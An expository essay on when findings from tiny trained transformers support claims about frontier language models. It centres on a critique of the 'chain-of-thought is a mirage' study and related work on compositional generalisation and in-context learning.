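# From toy models to frontier systems: when results on small language models support claims about large ones

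## Toy models, frontier models and the size of the gap

In language model research, a toy model is a very small model that researchers train from scratch, usually on artificial data, to study one question under controlled conditions. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Examples in late 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Both kinds share a basic design, the transformer, but differ greatly in scale. A student can train a toy model on a laptop. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of graphics processors. This is so expensive that a developer can train the model only once.

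Researchers often apply conclusions from toy models to frontier models. A typical paper describes a model of a few layers that fails at some task, or solves it by a method the researchers can trace, and then states the finding for language models in general. Some of these findings have held up in far larger models. Others have failed or held only in a modified form, and it is often hard to say why, because the larger models also had different training data and training settings, and were sometimes judged by a different measure of success.

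Toy models are cheap to train, but control is probably the better reason to use them. A researcher who generates the training data by a rule knows everything in it, and so can be certain whether a test question is out of distribution, meaning of a kind that the training data did not contain. Nobody can be certain of this with a corpus of thirty trillion tokens. The researcher can also train the same toy model fifty times, changing one thing at a time, and examine every number inside it.

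### How a transformer works

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It first looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the vocabulary. The length of each vector is the model's width. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the model's depth.

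Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward block. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head scores the relevance of each token so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to mix information from those tokens. The feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they received, so later layers can still use what earlier ones computed. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

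The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, in the embedding table and in the layers. During training, the model receives real text, and an algorithm nudges the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The training loss measures how far there is still to go:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token xₜ given the tokens before it. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. Researchers also quote the exponential of the loss, called perplexity, which is 4 in this example. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes the loss after this stage as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information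 in text.

This first stage of training, on general text, is called pretraining. Developers then apply post-training, which includes fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The training recipe consists of the architecture, the data, the settings and the length of training. Many current models also write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate reasoning steps, before they answer. The model feeds each token it writes back through all its layers, so it does more computation than if it answered directly.

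More depth gives a model more consecutive steps, since each layer can work on the previous layer's output; a four-layer model has only four. More width lets each token's vector carry more separate pieces of information. More heads let a layer run more lookups in parallel, for example with one head fetching the previous word while another fetches the subject of the sentence. More data adds facts and tasks that a smaller corpus lacks, and if the data is also more varied, the model can handle less of it with memorised answers.

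### Four configurations and a parameter count

The smallest model in the table below comes from *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained it on strings of letters. GPT-2 small is the smallest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019, and many toy models copy its architecture. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), come from its Chinese developer's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

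| Model | Layers | Width | Attention heads per layer | Parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model of Zhao and colleagues | 4 | 32 | 4 | 49,152 in the layers, plus embeddings | 456,976 four-letter strings per data set |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 12 | 124 million | 40 gigabytes of web text |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 128 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 7,168 | 128 | 1.6 trillion, of which 49 billion are active for each token | 33 trillion tokens |

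Unlike any real corpus, the toy data set covers every string the toy model could encounter, which is all 26⁴ = 456,976 possible strings of four letters.

A rule of thumb gives the number of parameters in the layers. In the standard design, a layer of width d has four attention matrices of size d × d, which makes 4d² parameters. The feed-forward block expands the vector to 4d values and then shrinks it back to d, using two matrices of 4d² parameters each, which adds 8d². A model with L layers therefore holds about 12 × L × d² parameters outside its embeddings. For the toy model and for Llama this gives:

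12 × 4 × 32² = 49,152

12 × 126 × 16,384² ≈ 406 billion

Llama's layers are about 8 million times larger by this count. Most of that comes from width. Llama has about 32 times as many layers as the toy model, but it is 512 times as wide, and the square of 512 is 262,144. (The rule lands so close to Llama's official total partly by luck. Llama departs from the standard design in both parts of the layer, and its layers really hold about 402 billion parameters, with some 4 billion more in the embeddings.)

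The rule fails for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, predicting 38 billion parameters when the model has 1.6 trillion, because the model uses a design called mixture of experts. Each layer contains 385 small feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one large block, and only seven of them run for any given token. These experts give DeepSeek-V4-Pro four times as many parameters as Llama, even though it is shallower and less than half as wide. The size of a mixture-of-experts model is also ambiguous, since it holds many more parameters in memory than it uses for any one token.

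Embeddings complicate the parameter count of small models. Each vocabulary entry adds 32 parameters to the toy model, so the embedding table has more parameters than the layers once the vocabulary passes 1,536 entries. A vocabulary of 10,000, modest for the kind of tokenizer Zhao and colleagues used, would take 320,000 parameters, more than six times as many as all four layers together. Embeddings make up about a third of the parameters in GPT-2 small and about one per cent in Llama. Most of a toy model's parameter count is thus a lookup table, and comparing totals makes the gap look smaller than it is. With that 10,000-entry vocabulary, Llama would have about 1.1 million times as many parameters as the toy model in total, but 8 million times as many in the layers, where the computation happens.

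Newer open-weight models are larger still. The Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi models reached 2.8 trillion parameters with K3 in July 2026. K3 has no row in the table because Moonshot did not disclose how many tokens it trained the model on, according to 腾讯科技's Chinese explainer *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. The leading closed models have no row either, because their developers do not publish layers, width, heads or training tokens. König and colleagues note that even the parameter counts of proprietary models are "routinely kept secret", so any figure for how many times smaller a toy model is than Claude or GPT-6 relies on a guess at the larger model's size. Open-weight models are the best available stand-in, and a reasonable one. K3's own technical report places it only slightly behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two leading closed models at the time, according to 吕 (2026), *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*,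 in the business outlet Yicai.

### What differs besides size

Frontier models have more layers and width than toy models, but they also differ in at least three other ways, each of which can change an experimental result while size stays the same. These differences make it much harder to tell when results carry over.

One difference between toy and frontier models is the variety of their training data. DeepSeek's corpus mixes web pages, mathematics, code, scientific papers and other long documents in many languages. DeepSeek also filters auto-generated and templated text out of its web data, whereas a toy model's training set usually consists entirely of such text.

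Another difference is post-training. DeepSeek first trained a set of specialist models, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning in its own domain, and used them to train the final model. Few toy models go through anything comparable, and the effect on ability can be large. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report by 机器之心 on Kaplan's post, sets out the post's figures for three successive Claude models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same pretraining loss, 0.279, yet they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower pretraining loss than its o3, a model with heavy reinforcement learning for reasoning, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A toy experiment that stops after pretraining provides no evidence about the effects of post-training.

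The remaining difference is in methods. According to 机器之心, Kaplan holds that recent growth in model capabilities has come mainly from better methods rather than more computation. He still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. So a 2026 frontier model may have used no more than two or three times the training computation of a far less capable 2024 model.

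DeepSeek's models show the same pattern. V4-Flash, the smaller model of the V4 generation, has 284 billion parameters, with 13 billion active for each token. Its predecessor, V3.2, has 671 billion, with 37 billion active. Before post-training, V4-Flash still scored higher on 17 of the 24 benchmarks that DeepSeek reports, though it fell well behind on one of the coding tests. DeepSeek credits better architecture, data and training. A few months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described a model that performs about as well as V4-Pro while activating far fewer parameters, and credited part of the gain to more careful selection of the training data.

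These comparisons show that size alone does not determine what a model can do. They are poor evidence about which of the other changes mattered, because those changes happened together. König and colleagues call this confounding and single out a model's age as a common source of it. A newer model tends to have both a newer architecture and newer data, some of it closer to the benchmarks, so it is unclear which of the two produced a better score.

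A cleaner test is to change a model's size while keeping the training nearly the same. DeepSeek came close to this with V4-Flash and V4-Pro, which it trained with largely the same methods on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. V4-Pro has nearly six times as many parameters, but its gains were very uneven. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, the score rose from 30.1 to 55.2, and on another test of factual recall it rose from 33.9 to 62.6. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it moved from 86.9 to 87.5, and on a set of Chinese school mathematics problems it fell from 93.6 to 90.9. Some of these tests leave little room for improvement above 90, which limits the difference they can show. Even so, someone who used only one of these tests could have reached opposite conclusions about the effect of size, depending on whether it measured factual recall or school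 mathematics.

### Five kinds of claim

Whether a toy result carries over also depends on what its authors claim. Papers that use small models make at least five kinds of claim:

1. that models can do something;
2. that they cannot do it;
3. that they do it by a certain mechanism;
4. that one design or training method works better than another;
5. that a larger model will reach a certain score.

One success is enough to show that models *can* do something. If a four-layer transformer sorts a list correctly, then transformers can sort lists of that length, and adding layers does not make this impossible. But the result does not show that a frontier model sorts the same way, or that ordinary pretraining on web text would have produced the skill.

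A claim that models *cannot* do something is much harder to extend from toy models to frontier models. A toy model may fail because it has too few layers, vectors that are too narrow, too little variety in its data or a bad learning rate (which sets how far each training step moves the parameters), and a frontier model differs on all of these. The important exception is a mathematical proof. If someone proves that a transformer of a given depth and width cannot solve problems beyond a certain length, anyone can put a larger model's depth and width into the formula and see whether the limit still matters.

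Claims about a larger model's mechanism require looking inside that model. Two models can give the same answers through different mechanisms, so matching behaviour is weak evidence that they share one. Papers make mistakes here more often than elsewhere, I suspect because it is natural to move from reporting that a model fails on unfamiliar inputs to explaining what it was doing all along.

The size of a training run can affect how much better one design is than another, and even which one is better. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A researcher with only the small run would see a gain barely worth pursuing. Some methods hurt performance in small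 runs but improve it in large ones.

Predictions of a score usually rest on a scaling law, a formula fitted to smaller runs that predicts loss or another result from model size, data and computation. One advantage of these predictions over the other kinds of claim is that training the large model shows plainly whether they were right.

### External and construct validity

König and colleagues offer a vocabulary for what can go wrong between a small experiment and a large conclusion. They borrow it from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to argue from the experiment they could afford to the question they cared about. Their starting point is the effect of one change to one training recipe:

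τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here ψ is the recipe, a is the change (such as adding mathematical text to the training data), y is the measured outcome, and ∅ means no change. The effect τ is the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it. The formula includes the recipe because the same change can have different effects under different recipes.

Two of the four kinds of validity concern the experiment itself. Statistical validity is whether the estimate is reliable given a limited number of noisy runs, and internal validity is whether the change caused the difference. Small models do well on both, since a researcher can do many runs and hold everything else fixed, but they do less well on the other two kinds.

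A finding has external validity if it holds for the models people apply it to, not only for those the researchers tested. Suppose that adding mathematical text to the training data raises the reasoning score of a model with 1 billion parameters by six points. Even a flawless experiment on that model would not show whether the same change would raise the score of a model with 90 billion parameters by six points, raise it by one, or lower it.

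An experiment has construct validity if it measures what its conclusion is about. König and colleagues discuss an example from privacy research. To find out how much private text a model leaks after pretraining, researchers often fine-tune a finished model on that text for several passes, because repeating the pretraining would cost too much. But repetition makes a model memorise more, while examples that appear only once, early in pretraining, tend to be forgotten. The fine-tuning experiment therefore overstates how much a model leaks after pretraining, even though it uses a model of the right size.

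The distinction matters for toy models because they usually have both weaknesses. König and colleagues write mainly about proxy models, which are scaled-down versions of a planned large model. These follow the same recipe with far less computation, and settings such as the learning rate are adjusted to the size. A proxy model keeps the original change and the original outcome, so its main weakness is external validity. A toy model trained on strings of letters changes the data and the task as well. To draw a conclusion about reasoning from it, a researcher has to argue that shifting letters along the alphabet is a fair stand-in for reasoning, however large the model is.

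In discussing external validity, König and colleagues point out that experiments on proxy models alone cannot show that a result carries across scale. A hundred small runs can establish a precise trend among small models, but claiming that the trend continues means extrapolating to models outside that set. The problem is especially clear for abilities that appear only above a certain size. Every proxy below that size will score near zero, and we cannot tell from those scores where the threshold is or whether there is one.

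The direct remedy is to repeat the experiment on a larger model and compare the results. Where that costs too much, König and colleagues point to theory that explains why a result should hold across sizes, and to the field's record of how well its small-scale findings have held up when others tested them. That record is fairly good for the loss after pretraining, which tends to follow the trend from smaller runs, but mixed for other outcomes, such as benchmark scores.

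## A four-layer model and the claim that chain-of-thought reasoning is a mirage

In August 2025, Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University trained the smallest model in the table of configurations to transform short strings of letters while writing out its intermediate steps. It failed on almost everything its training data had not covered. They concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning in language models generally is "a brittle mirage", an imitation of the reasoning in the training data that breaks down outside it. A revised version of the paper, published in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics venue, addresses the obvious objection that the model was far too small to support such a general claim. It repeats the experiments on models up to tens of thousands of times larger and reaches the same conclusion.

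### The letter task

The environment, which Zhao and colleagues call DataAlchemy, has two basic operations on four-letter strings. A rotation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, starting again from A after Z, so A becomes N and N becomes A. A shift moves every letter one position to the left and puts the first letter at the end. For the string COLD, a rotation followed by a shift gives:

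COLD → PBYQ → BYQP

The model receives the string and two labels, one for each operation. It must write the intermediate string, PBYQ, with the label of the remaining operation, and then the answer, BYQP. The prompt does not define the labels, so the model can learn their meanings only from its training examples.

A program can work out the correct chain for any of the 456,976 possible strings, which makes marking automatic. The strictest measure, exact match, counts a question as correct only if both the intermediate step and the answer are right. In one set of tests the question was always to rotate a string twice, and only the training data varied:

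| Pairs of operations in the training data | What was new in the test | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate, rotate | Nothing | 100% |
| Rotate, shift; shift, rotate; shift, shift | The combination | 0.01% |
| Rotate, shift | The combination, after less varied training | 0% |
| Shift, shift | The operation itself | 0% |

Changes in length were just as damaging. A model trained on four-letter strings scored zero on strings of two, three, five and six letters. It answered with four letters when given five. A model trained on two-step chains padded its work to two steps when asked for a single rotation. Adding, deleting or replacing tokens in the prompt also lowered accuracy, and changing more tokens lowered it further.

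Fine-tuning on chains of the missing kind quickly repaired these failures, even when the new examples made up only a few parts in ten thousand of the data. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly widens the range of questions a model can handle without giving it a general method. But the speed of the repair is also evidence against simple memorisation. The new examples can include only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so a model that then gets the other strings right has learned an operation it can apply to them.

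### Why the new combination failed

The second row of the table is the most interesting, because the model's training had included both operations, each in both positions. Asked to rotate AAAD twice, the model wrote the correct intermediate string, NNNQ, and the correct label for a second rotation. It then shifted the letters instead of rotating them, and answered NNQN rather than AAAD. Zhao and colleagues report that the intermediate steps were correct throughout this test and only the final answers were wrong. They attribute the errors to the model copying the most similar chain it had seen in training.

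That is probably right, and the training data may explain why it happened. In the three pairs the model saw, a shift always followed an initial rotation. The rules "do what the second label indicates" and "after an initial rotation, shift" therefore fit the data equally well, and the model behaved as if it had learned the second. A special rule like this adds almost no complexity when there are only two operations, but with twenty, the model would need an unwieldy collection of them, and reading the label would be much simpler.

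Even the 0.01 per cent success rate may be luck. Shifting instead of rotating gives the right answer for strings such as ANAN, which both operations turn into NANA. There are 26 such strings, about 0.006 per cent of the total, which rounds to 0.01. Zhao and colleagues traced a stray success in a related test to the same coincidence.

They also found correct answers with incorrect working. Rotating and then shifting gives the same result as shifting and then rotating, so a model trained on one order can answer questions about the other while writing the wrong intermediate string. When the researchers added a third operation, for which order does matter, exact match on the reversed order was zero. This mismatch relates to a separate dispute over whether the written steps contribute to the answer at all. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study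 in which removing half of a model's reasoning steps barely hurt its performance. A model could depend heavily on its written steps and still fail on new problems, or depend little on them and succeed, so evidence on one question does not settle the other.

### Goedecke's objections

Sean Goedecke, one of the critics of the first version, called the experiment interesting but its conclusions unsupported in his blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* One of his complaints was the model's size, which he put at about 600,000 parameters. (The revised paper lists a model with the same layers, width and heads at 68,000, and the embedding table probably explains the difference.) He argued that reasoning models appeared only in late 2024 because earlier models could not do things like keep track of several possible solutions at once. He therefore doubted that the results would carry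 over to models with 1, 10 or 100 billion parameters.

Goedecke's other main objection would apply to a model of any size. He takes reasoning to mean choosing between approaches, and current models often stop, express doubt about a step and try something else in their written reasoning. Rotating COLD and then shifting it has only one correct procedure. Goedecke calls this computation rather than reasoning, and notes that the toy task leaves no room for a change of direction. In König and colleagues' terms, this is a problem of construct validity.

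The objection is a good reason to question the word "reasoning" in the paper's title, but the failure still matters because most reasoning includes stretches of routine computation. If a model can rotate a string once but not twice in a row, being able to choose between approaches will not help it much.

Goedecke also complains that Zhao and colleagues never compare their models with people, who rely on templates and do badly outside their own field too. How much this matters depends on the test. A person who had learned both operations could easily rotate a string twice, so the comparison makes the model look worse there. In the last row of the table, the comparison reveals a problem with the test itself. A person who had only ever seen shifts would have to guess what an unexplained label for another operation meant. Any reasoner should score zero on that test, so the model's zero is no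 evidence about whether it reasons.

The first version did include an example from a commercial model. Asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year, Google's Gemini correctly worked out that 1776 was a leap year but then concluded that it was a normal year. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* tried the same question on GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both answered correctly, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which showed no chain of thought and got it wrong. A single question is weak evidence for or against the paper's claim.

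### The same task with larger models

Zhao and colleagues address the size objection in the revised paper. They trained models from scratch in two architectures, modelled on GPT and Llama, with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. The largest have 26 layers and a width of 3,072. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and the instruction-tuned Qwen3 14B on DataAlchemy. The pattern held at every size. Larger models learned the training material faster and did better on tests that differed slightly from it, but they failed in the same way when the tests differed more. They conclude that the gap between training and test data, "rather than model choice", is the dominant factor.

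This is a fairly strong answer to Goedecke's doubt that the result would hold at a billion or ten billion parameters, since on this task it did. The failure persisted in a model with 26 layers and a width of 3,072, so it is hard to attribute the original failure to having only four layers and a width of 32.

But Zhao and colleagues enlarged the model without changing the training data. In the from-scratch experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model still learns from four-letter strings, a couple of operations and a handful of their combinations, so it has more than 6,000 parameters for every string in the data set. Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, had about 38 tokens of training text for every parameter. Frontier developers enlarge the model and the data together, and the new data is also more varied.

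If the models failed because two rules fitted the training data equally well, this result is expected, since adding parameters gives a model no information about which rule the researchers intended. A larger model might still have learned the more general rule, so it is informative that these did not. The experiment removes the difference in size between the toy model and ordinary language models but not the difference in training data, and the paper's claim was about data. Its results fit the view that data matters more than size, but they do not show what a large model does after varied training.

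### What the fine-tuned models show

The results for Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B seem to answer this, because both models were pretrained on an enormous variety of text before they were fine-tuned on DataAlchemy. After fine-tuning, both scored 100 per cent on the chains they had trained on. On the new combination, Llama scored 8.52 per cent and Qwen 0.01 per cent, and both scored zero on the two harder tests. Both also scored 100 per cent on two-step chains, but at the unfamiliar lengths of one and three steps, the best result was Qwen's 0.26 per cent on three steps.

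The fine-tuning was long as well as narrow. Zhao and colleagues ran 24,000 training steps with 128 examples in each, or about three million examples. For the test of chain length, every example had exactly two steps. That is good evidence that the answer always has two steps, and the models learned to produce two, though Qwen3 14B could presumably produce one-step answers before the fine-tuning.

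The scores fit two explanations for the failure. Perhaps these models never had a general ability to follow a sequence of instructions. Or perhaps they had it, and the fine-tuning trained them to do something narrower whenever they saw a prompt in this format. Comparing each model with its version from before the fine-tuning would help to show which is right. A researcher could explain the two operations in a prompt to the original Qwen3 14B and ask it to rotate a string twice. If it succeeded, the later failure would be an effect of the fine-tuning, and would be weak evidence about the model's reasoning in general.

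Zhao and colleagues report that the models gave random answers to DataAlchemy questions before fine-tuning, and take this as evidence that the data was new to them. The data was new, but the labels were unexplained, so nobody could have done better than guess. The problem resembles the one in König and colleagues' privacy example, where fine-tuning is used as a substitute for pretraining and gives misleading results about it.

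The two models are also a poor test of the effect of size, because they come from different developers and differ in data and post-training. The smaller one did far better on the new combination, but given these other differences, the comparison cannot show that smaller models generalise better or that size makes no difference.

### The error bound

The paper supports its experiments with a theorem. Let R_test be a model's average loss on the test questions and R_train its average loss on n training examples. Let B be the largest loss possible on any question. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

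R_test ≤ R_train + 2B × Δ + B × √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

The last term allows for chance in the sample and shrinks as n grows. Δ measures how far the test data is from the training data. In the revised version, it is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no questions in common. The limit on the error rises as Δ grows.

This is an upper limit, so it cannot show that the error is high. The inequality would hold for a model that answered every test question correctly as well as for one that failed them all. Proving that models must fail on unfamiliar data would require a lower limit that rises with Δ, and no such limit can hold for every model, because some models generalise.

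The limit is also too loose to rule anything out in the tests that matter here. If the training data contain no examples of two rotations, the training and test questions do not overlap and Δ equals 1. The theorem then guarantees that the average loss is at most 2B plus two nonnegative terms. Since B is by definition the largest possible loss, every model, trained or not, meets this guarantee.

Model size can affect both the error on the left-hand side of the inequality and the training loss on the right, even though the formula has no term for the number of parameters. The inequality holds for models of every size, but their errors can still be very different, so the missing term doesn't support the claim that size does not matter.

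The term is also missing for a more technical reason. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, and treats the model's losses on its training examples as independent. They would be if the model were fixed in advance, but training adjusts its parameters to those examples, so they are not. Measuring R_train on fresh examples of the same kind would repair the proof. Bounds for trained models usually have to allow for how flexible the model is, and that allowance tends to depend on the model's size.

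A bound of this kind appears in work by Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They consider a task of T steps for which the model has seen examples of each kind of step but never the whole chain. Their limit on the final error depends on the sum of the errors on single steps, plus terms for limited data. Leaving out constants, the largest of those terms for a big model is:

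√(T × Θ × d × H × τ / n)

Here Θ is the number of parameters, d the width, H the number of attention heads, n the number of training examples for each step and τ a slowly growing factor. The term grows with model size, but this does not prove that larger models reason worse, because a larger model may make fewer errors on each step, which lowers another part of the same limit. Likewise, the absence of a size term does not prove that size is irrelevant.

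### Enlarging the data instead

The complementary experiment keeps the model's size fixed and widens its training data. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) ran a version of it before the mirage paper, in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*. They trained transformers from scratch on six-token strings, using the same two kinds of operation as the mirage paper, replacing symbols and rearranging positions. Their 21 basic functions combine into more than 3,000 or about 4 million chains, depending on the setup. After seeing very few of these combinations, the models could carry out a great many new ones, and they did better when they wrote out the intermediate results. However, when particular functions had appeared only at particular places in the chain, the models failed on some other orders. Zhao and colleagues' data had a similar gap, since an initial rotation was never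 followed by a second one.

Liang and colleagues ran a closely similar fine-tuning experiment, though not a replication. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, which is smaller than either model in the mirage paper, on strings of six symbols with five operations: reversing, substituting, duplicating, removing duplicates and rotating. Then they tested it on longer chains. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

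| Training data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps only | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Three-step chains | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three- and five-step chains | 100 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Three-step chains, no written steps | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

The model in the second row was trained only on three-step chains, yet it got 79 per cent of nine-step chains right. Liang and colleagues also left one operation out of all the longer training chains, so that it appeared in training only on its own. Accuracy on nine-step chains then ranged from 67 to 87 per cent, depending on which operation was left out. A 4-billion-parameter model thus did well on new combinations and new lengths, where models with 8 and 14 billion parameters had almost completely failed.

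Model size cannot explain that difference, but several other things could. Liang and colleagues used more operations and far fewer training examples, around 5,000 single steps or the equivalent in longer chains. Their chains also restate all the remaining operations at each step, so every step looks like the start of a new, shorter problem. When they removed this restatement, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85 to 68 per cent. It is unclear which of these changes contributed most to the difference.

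Their results also partly support Zhao and colleagues. A model that gets 99.3 per cent of three-step chains right makes an error on roughly one step in 450. At that rate it should get about 98 per cent of nine-step chains right, but it got only 79 per cent right. Chains longer than those in training are harder than their extra steps alone would predict, though some of the drop in accuracy may come from strings that grow longer as the model duplicates symbols.

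The mathematics experiments in *Composition-RL* (2026) separate the effects of data and size more cleanly. The researchers joined pairs of existing problems, so that the model needed the answer to the first to solve the second, and used them for reinforcement learning in models of four sizes. They then tested the models on chains of three problems. Without the paired problems in training, models with 4, 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters averaged 40, 46, 70 and 58 per cent. With them, the same models averaged 69, 74, 80 and 78 per cent. The 4-billion-parameter model trained with the pairs scored about as well as the 14-billion-parameter model trained without them. Size also mattered, although the 30-billion-parameter model scored below the 14-billion-parameter model both with and without the pairs.

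Comparing models by size also leaves out differences in training method. Zhao and colleagues trained every model to predict the next token of a correct chain. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model a set of string functions and then used reinforcement learning on combinations of them. The model learned to carry out new combinations, including longer ones than it had practised, while next-token training on the same data produced no such gains. Similarly, according to the summary of *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, a 2026 conference paper, supervised fine-tuning often confines models to the kinds of reasoning they have seen.

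Reinforcement learning does not always produce new combinations of skills on its own. In *Select and Improve* (2026), it extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without them it brought no improvement, even though the model had each individual skill. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. Liang and colleagues' model, by contrast, reached new combinations with supervised training alone.

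Small models can also solve problems that need more reasoning steps than their training examples did. In one experiment from *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026), a transformer trained on examples that needed at most four steps went on to solve examples that needed up to eleven. Results like this make it hard to blame the original failure on the use of a toy model, since a toy model with different training data could have supported the opposite claim.

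The sceptics also have evidence from more realistic tasks. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, models often scored above 69 per cent on individual skills after reinforcement learning but failed almost all problems that required two of them together. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) had better results with programs that simulate moving objects. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined skills in new ways, up from almost none before training. It stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively new kind of solution. Both studies used models from 2025, and the second used a small one, so their low scores don't show the limits of current systems. The results suggest that recombining familiar steps and inventing new ones are different abilities, and that success at the first is weak evidence of the second.

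### A test for frontier models

Zhao and colleagues have good evidence for a narrower claim than the one in their title. If the training data contains only a few fixed patterns, next-token training can produce a model that follows the patterns instead of the instructions, and a larger model trained on the same data can do the same. The model's written steps may look sensible while its answer is wrong. This finding is useful to anyone who fine-tunes a model on one narrow format and expects it to stay flexible.

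Testing the wider claim on a frontier model would require a different experiment. Researchers would invent a set of operations at random after the model's training had finished, so that the training data would be very unlikely to contain them. The prompt would explain each operation well enough for a careful reader to solve every problem. The researchers would not fine-tune the model or limit the number of steps it could write out.

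The test would also need a familiar version of the same problems. Rotating letters by 13 places is a well-known cipher with many examples on the web, whereas a random substitution table is new every time. If the model did well with the cipher but failed with an equally long chain of random substitutions, that would support the mirage claim. If accuracy fell at the same rate in both versions as the chains grew, the more likely cause would be errors accumulating from step to step, as they do for people. To meet Goedecke's second objection, some problems should have several possible approaches, at least one of which looks promising but fails.

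Even this would not show whether size or data caused the outcome, because developers do not publish what their frontier models trained on. Separating the two would require training a small and a large model on narrow data and another such pair on varied data, then giving all four the same tests. The revised mirage paper compares small and large models, but only on narrow data.

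## Learning from examples in the prompt: how the variety of training data changes the result

In-context learning means doing a new task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. For example, a language model given five film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and a sixth with no label can label the sixth. Attention heads that find and continue earlier patterns help make this possible. In-context learning suits research on training variety better than the letter-transformation experiments did, because every prompt demonstrates its own task and researchers can generate as many different training tasks as they like.

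### Lines, waves and a headline

For *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (November 2023), Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni trained a transformer at Google DeepMind on mathematical functions instead of text. It had 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer, a width of 256 and 9.5 million parameters. They describe the model as GPT-2 scale. It has as many layers as GPT-2 small but about a thirteenth of the parameters. Each training sequence listed inputs and outputs of a single function, and the model learned to predict each output from the pairs before it. Training used about a billion sequences, each with a newly drawn function.

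The functions came from a few families. In one experiment, half were dense linear functions, where all 20 input numbers affect the output, and half were sparse ones, where only two do. These call for different methods. A good method for a sparse function is to find the two inputs that matter, while 16 examples are too few to determine the 20 coefficients of a dense one. The prompt did not name the family, yet the model did nearly as well on each as a model trained on that family alone. It could evidently identify the family from the examples and then fit the function.

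The model did badly on functions outside the training families. When trained only on sparse functions, it made poor predictions on dense ones. For a cleaner test, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of one-input functions, straight lines and cosine waves. The model could continue either, but when the examples came from a weighted sum of the two, which looks like a wave on a slope, its predictions were erratic unless the line or the wave dominated. It also did badly on waves with very low or very high frequencies. The average frequency in training was 1, and at most about a hundred of the billion training sequences had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

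The press and social media treated this as a finding about transformers in general. Business Insider reported that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) seemed to have suffered "a major blow", though it mentioned that the model was far smaller than GPT-4. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the outlet that "we shouldn't get too crazy about imminent AGI". Jim Fan of Nvidia asked why anyone was surprised, since training data has to cover whatever the test covers. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton said the paper "isn't even about LLMs" (large language models), but he welcomed the reaction because he thought people had been too slow to accept their limits.

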